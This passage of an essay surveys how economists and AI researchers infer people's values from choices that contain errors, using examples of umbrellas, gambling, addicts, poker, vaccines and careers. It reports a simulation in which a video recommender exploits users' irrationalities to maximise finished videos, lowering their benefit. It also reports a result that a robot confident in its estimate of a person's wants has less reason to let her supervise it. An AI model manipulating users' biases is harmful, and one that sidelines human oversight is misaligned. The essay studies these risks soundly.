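Economists have long faced a related problem in judging which policies make people better off, because evidence that people choose inconsistently has undermined their usual method. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give up the search for hidden aims. They argue that choices can guide an outsider simply because they are the person's choices, whether or not they reflect an underlying aim. When choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel propose following only the consistent part. Option *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

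Suppose a shop sells a sturdy umbrella, a cheap one and a torn one. Nora buys the sturdy umbrella if the assistant has just shown her a film of people caught in a storm, and the cheap one otherwise. She never buys the torn one. The rule ranks the torn umbrella below the other two and leaves those two unranked. It can't rank options in a circle if the person would choose something from any menu. Someone who unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three, because each option would be ruled out by another.

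Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule makes more comparisons without ever overruling a choice. But never overruling a choice is a drawback for a machine meant to help people with their mistakes. The rule doesn't rank the sturdy umbrella against the cheap one, where Nora might want advice. Worse, if a chess player always takes a certain pawn, even though this lets her opponent checkmate her, the rule implies that taking the pawn is better for her.

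To let the rule settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to first exclude some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person. If the film manipulated Nora, the analyst should ignore the purchase she made after seeing it, and the rule favours the cheap umbrella. If the film informed her by reminding her that cheap umbrellas turn inside out in a storm, the analyst should ignore the other purchase, and the rule favours the sturdy umbrella. Her purchases are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide whether a vivid reminder is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, and that decision determines what Nora is said to want.

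Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a person who prefers one option when choosing in advance and another when the moment comes. They write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve" the controversy over which choice to exclude. They do suggest that a circumstance counts as part of an option if it would mean the same to the person when a planner chose for her. A car's colour meets this test. The time at which she chooses does not, because it describes the act of choosing, which changes when the planner takes over. But they accept that different analysts will draw the line differently.

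Armstrong's second post shows how much depends on this line. Nearly everyone agrees that anchoring, as when an irrelevant high number makes people offer more for a product, is a mistake. If buyers instead offer more after the seller compliments them than after the seller insults them, Armstrong sees this as partly a mistake and partly reasonable. If the exchange is broadcast to the world, he sees paying less to someone who insults you as perfectly rational. In each case, something that doesn't change the product changes the offer, and people reach different verdicts because they have different views about what ought to matter. A reader of the post pointed out that someone could in principle enjoy being anchored and happily pay for it. We dismiss this because we don't think people care about such things.

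### Using obvious wants to find errors

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), are more ambitious than Bernheim and Rangel because they try to recover both what people want and how they go wrong. They first identify a systematic error in a setting where people's wants are obvious, then allow for that error where the wants are less clear.

One example is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that after several heads in a row a fair coin is due to land tails. Suppose a person has just seen three heads and can choose between two bets on the next flip. The first pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, and the second pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. With a fair coin, the first is worth $105 on average and the second $102.50, but she takes the second. After three tails, she favours heads in the same way, and before any flips she takes the better bet. If she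 values a dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that a streak is about to end.

She then bets with fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. When there has been no streak, she takes the larger bets. An observer who assumed that she believed the coin was fair would be baffled that she seems to throw away fruit after a streak. Suppose instead that she thinks tails has a 70% chance. By her reckoning, the bet she chose pays 1.2 apples and 2.8 oranges on average, and the other pays 3.5 apples and 1.5 oranges. She has given up 2.3 apples to gain 1.3 oranges, so even this bad bet shows that an orange is worth at least about 1.8 times as much to her as an apple.

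This is the strongest of the economists' methods. Like the method for inferring people's beliefs about a spacecraft's controls, it requires that we know what people want in one setting and that their errors there carry over to other settings. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that a theorist could say that someone who bets on tails after three heads simply likes making that bet. They reject this account because the gambler's fallacy predicts what she will do in new situations, whereas the theorist has to invent a new taste each time. That is a good reason, but preferring theories that generalise would not rule out a theory that reversed both her wants and her errors.

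A person's choices can leave questions about her welfare open even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose someone gives money whenever a charity collector rings her doorbell. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only because refusing would make her feel guilty, in which case she would be happier if the collector had never come. A machine that manages her doorbell needs to know which is true, but she gives either way. Watching whether she hides from collectors would not settle it, because hiding could make her feel guilty too. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that all claims about welfare in economics rest on assumptions that choices can't confirm, and that economists should therefore also consider other evidence, such as surveys and brain scans.

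Kőszegi and Rabin also describe a case where people's choices alone reveal a mistake. In a 2002 experiment by Giordano and colleagues, long-term heroin addicts stated how much they would pay for a dose of a heroin substitute at a fixed time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who needed one, though all of them were choosing for the same future condition. At least one group must have been misjudging how much they would want the drug. Kőszegi and Rabin think it was the satisfied group, who did not fully appreciate a craving they weren't feeling. An observer could test this by asking again when the time came. But if the addicts then offered a lot, the observer would have learned how strong the craving was, but not whether satisfying it would do them any good.

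Learning people's errors is also risky, because the same knowledge can be used against them. According to the abstract of *Steering Fallible Consumers* on Botond Koszegi's home page, when online companies use good information about consumers' mistakes to steer them, the steering typically harms them, sometimes severely.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day out of a thousand. Each video has five features that appeal to a user's preferences, such as its story, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as a cliffhanger. The closer both sets of features are to the user's own profile, the likelier she is to watch to the end, and finished videos are all the system is rewarded for. Her benefit depends only on how well the video fits her preferences, with a score of 0 for doing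 something else:

| What the system does | Videos finished | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows her preferences and irrationalities, and picks the video she is likeliest to finish | 77% | −2.4 |
| Knows her preferences, and picks the video that suits them best | 46% | +3 |

In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a system that knew only the user's preferences and one that knew only her irrationalities were equally good at getting her to watch videos, but the second initially did her more harm. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for a machine to learn values directly than to learn biases and work out the values from them. This is hard to do from behaviour, since they also accept that a machine can't learn values from behaviour without extra assumptions. Most of the harm in the simulation also comes from rewarding the system for finished videos. A system rewarded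 for benefiting the user could have used its knowledge of her irrationalities to avoid showing her cliffhangers.

### Looking inside the mind

The theorems about what behaviour can't reveal apply to an observer who sees only what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way around them in an appendix to their 2018 paper, using the poker player Alice. They imagine that Alice is a computer program and that the observer can read it. Here are two programs she might be running:

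- Estimate the chance that Alice will win from the cards. Call if it is above one half, and otherwise fold.
- Estimate the chance that Alice will win from how Bob is behaving. Call if it is below one half, and otherwise fold.

When Alice has strong cards and Bob is playing confidently, both programs call. Yet it seems clear that in the first program Alice wants the money, and in the second she wants Bob to win. An observer could also tell these two programs apart by watching for longer, because they would behave differently in other hands, for example if her cards were weak. Reading the program could still help when two programs behave alike in every hand but arrive at their choices differently.

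Armstrong and Mindermann add that the observer has to know that the names in the program mean what they seem to mean. If the number in the second program actually tracked *Bob's* chance of winning, then calling when it is below one half would be a sensible way to make money. The observer could look at what makes the number go up, but a number that rises whenever Bob's position improves might be either a correct estimate of his chances or Alice's hopelessly wrong estimate of her own. This is an instance of an old puzzle about how symbols get their meaning, and with a human brain the observer would not even have names to interpret.

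Armstrong has tried to extend the idea to people. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, he suggests that we judge situations using small, fleeting mental models. Someone may briefly think that a friend is being silly, that the second prize is actually better, or that she herself is irrational around a certain person. These fragments label some actions and outcomes as better than others. Armstrong proposes building a person's preferences from these labels, and lists three ways of finding them: reading them directly from the brain, noticing when someone feels regret or surprise, and trusting certain statements made in certain circumstances. A later version, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), leaves most of the inference to the AI, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining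 what it finds.

A scanner that could read such fragments might show that people are sincere when they call anchoring a bias, the example Armstrong gives in the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants: non-human Alice* (2018). That would remove one reason to distrust what people say about their own errors. It could also show that someone expected rain when she left her umbrella behind, which would rule out a false belief as the explanation. The studies of dopamine in rats have already given observers a reason not to treat effort as a sign of enjoyment.

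But no brain scanner could show whether a person's values are her urges, her enjoyment or her considered opinions. A complete description of a smoker's brain might include both a strong craving and a thought that she ought to stop. Counting the thought rather than the craving as her value requires a normative assumption, just as it did when the observer could see only her behaviour. Armstrong acknowledges that identifying preferences with the labels in people's mental models is such an assumption.

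A commenter on the 2018 post thought this was the most promising approach to learning values but saw practical difficulties. A scanner would have to distinguish a person's own judgements from her brain's model of what someone else would think, and someone would have to decide whether reflexes express values. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that their methods weren't good enough for this and wouldn't be within ten years. Armstrong replied that brain scanning was currently at the "science fiction" end of the possibilities, but he hoped that having a definition of preferences would at least help to show when simpler methods, such as asking people, are likely to fail.

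The same post suggests, more practically, that because people's judgements of one another often agree, a machine could learn the assumptions behind those judgements and apply them to anyone. The commenter objected that these assumptions are no easier to identify than people's preferences. Armstrong agreed, though he did not think either task was hopeless. A machine that learned the judgements perfectly would also pick up their errors, perhaps including a tendency to overrate people's rationality.

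### Whether there is a rational agent inside to find

All these methods try to remove a person's errors to find what she wanted underneath. In 2016 the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argued that this assumes, without justification, that a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences sits inside a faulty psychological shell. Nora could reason without error and still want the sturdy umbrella after seeing the film and the cheap one otherwise, because logic doesn't require her to care about the same things in every setting. If so, the question of which purchase was the mistake has no answer.

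This objection is stronger for some errors than for others. A chess player who overlooked a checkmate made a mistake in a plain sense, since she will say so as soon as she sees it, and we can agree with her without a theory of an inner agent. The objection is much more damaging when removing the error leaves several candidates for what the person wants. It does not apply to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, because they never claim that it finds hidden preferences. Armstrong's approach also partly avoids it, since he thinks of a machine as constructing a person's preferences from fragments that may contradict each other. But then two reasonable methods could construct different preferences for the same person, and neither would be wrong.

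*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a related criticism of AI research. It rejects the views that people approximately maximise a utility or reward function and that rationality means maximising expected utility. It argues that preferences are not the most basic facts about what people value, so even a complete list of someone's preferences would not fully capture their values.

One thing it leaves out is the reasons. In de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a woman called Miriam gets a flu vaccination. An observer might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, but she wants the vaccine only because she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes to calculate the value of an outcome *o* as

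*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values the outcome *o* for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes *x* that *o* affects, and Impact is how much *o* changes the expected value of *x*, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, that being vaccinated has no value in itself, and that she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 8%. She expects to lose 20 without the vaccine and 8 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 12 to her.

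An observer who knows this can predict that a nasal spray that cut the risk to 4% would be worth 16 to her, though nobody has ever offered her one, and that a vaccine would be worth nothing to her if she was already immune. An observer who had recorded only that being vaccinated is worth 12 could not predict the value of the spray, and would keep offering her injections even if she was immune. De Font-Reaulx argues that people predict each other's values in the same way. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone cares about.

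This is a good argument against attaching rewards to whatever a person happens to do, but it doesn't refute reward functions in general, because *r*(*o*) is itself a reward function. An observer who gives the flu a large negative reward and knows what vaccines do would make the same predictions about the spray. It is harder to work out that Miriam cares about the flu. Her visit to the clinic could equally reflect a wish to avoid illness, protect her grandmother or satisfy her employer, and the observer must rely on what it already believes about people to choose between these explanations. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a machine should do when a reason is false. If someone smokes only because she believes that it barely affects her health, it is unclear whether a machine should help her to smoke.

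### Options that a person can't compare

A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. People often find that neither description fits, which means their preferences are *incomplete*. Suppose Nora has offers of a teaching job near her mother and a job on a research ship. She can't say that either is better. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary on the ship would settle the matter, but it doesn't.

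Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study what happens when a machine ignores the possibility that a person can't compare some options. They use an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from her choices. The robot can either act or leave the decision to her. They prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

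Suppose the extra salary is worth 1 unit to Nora, and the observer uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. If the observer thought she valued the two jobs equally before the ship's pay went up, it now expects her to choose the ship 88% of the time. If she still picks each job half the time, the observer will conclude that she doesn't care about money or that she chooses almost at random. Both conclusions are wrong, and more choices of the same kind would make the observer more confident.

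This mistake could affect how the robot treats Nora. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will always let a fully rational person supervise its decisions, but will let a person of limited rationality do so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. A robot that takes Nora's hesitation for carelessness, and is sure of its own estimate, therefore has less reason to let her decide, even though most people would want to make this sort of decision themselves. The same confusion can arise when developers train language models on comparisons between answers, since raters usually have to pick one. Letting raters say that they can't compare two answers would be an easy improvement, although some would no doubt use that option to save effort.

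### Helping without knowing everything, or without inferring values at all

One reply to these objections is that many machines don't need a full account of anyone's values. De Font-Reaulx grants that a system that only chooses the next song in a playlist has to be right about very little, and that the problem grows with the number of outcomes a machine can influence. For a thermostat or a route planner, a single rough reward function may be enough, and Nora's inability to rank two careers makes no difference. But Gorman and Armstrong's video system had an equally narrow task and left its users worse off, because its designers had rewarded it for the wrong thing. A narrow task limits the damage a mistaken reward function can do, but designers can still choose the wrong one.

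A more radical approach is to help people without inferring what they want. In 2024 Myers and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much the person's actions influence what happens next. Such an assistant might clear obstacles out of someone's way without guessing where they are going. The team tested the idea in small simulated worlds and in the cooking game Overcooked. This approach avoids the problem of telling values from errors in many everyday cases, since someone carrying two heavy bags will nearly always be glad of an open door.

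The approach still relies on the normative assumption that more influence is good for people. A parent who is letting her child win at chess doesn't want an assistant that keeps her in the game. Beth, who took a detour to avoid the Donut Store, would be worse off with an assistant that made the shorter route easier and so steered her back to it. The person who gives to charity out of guilt gains an option each time a collector rings the doorbell, but would rather not have it. To serve any of these people well, an assistant would have to know that they prefer less choice, so it would still have to learn something about their values.
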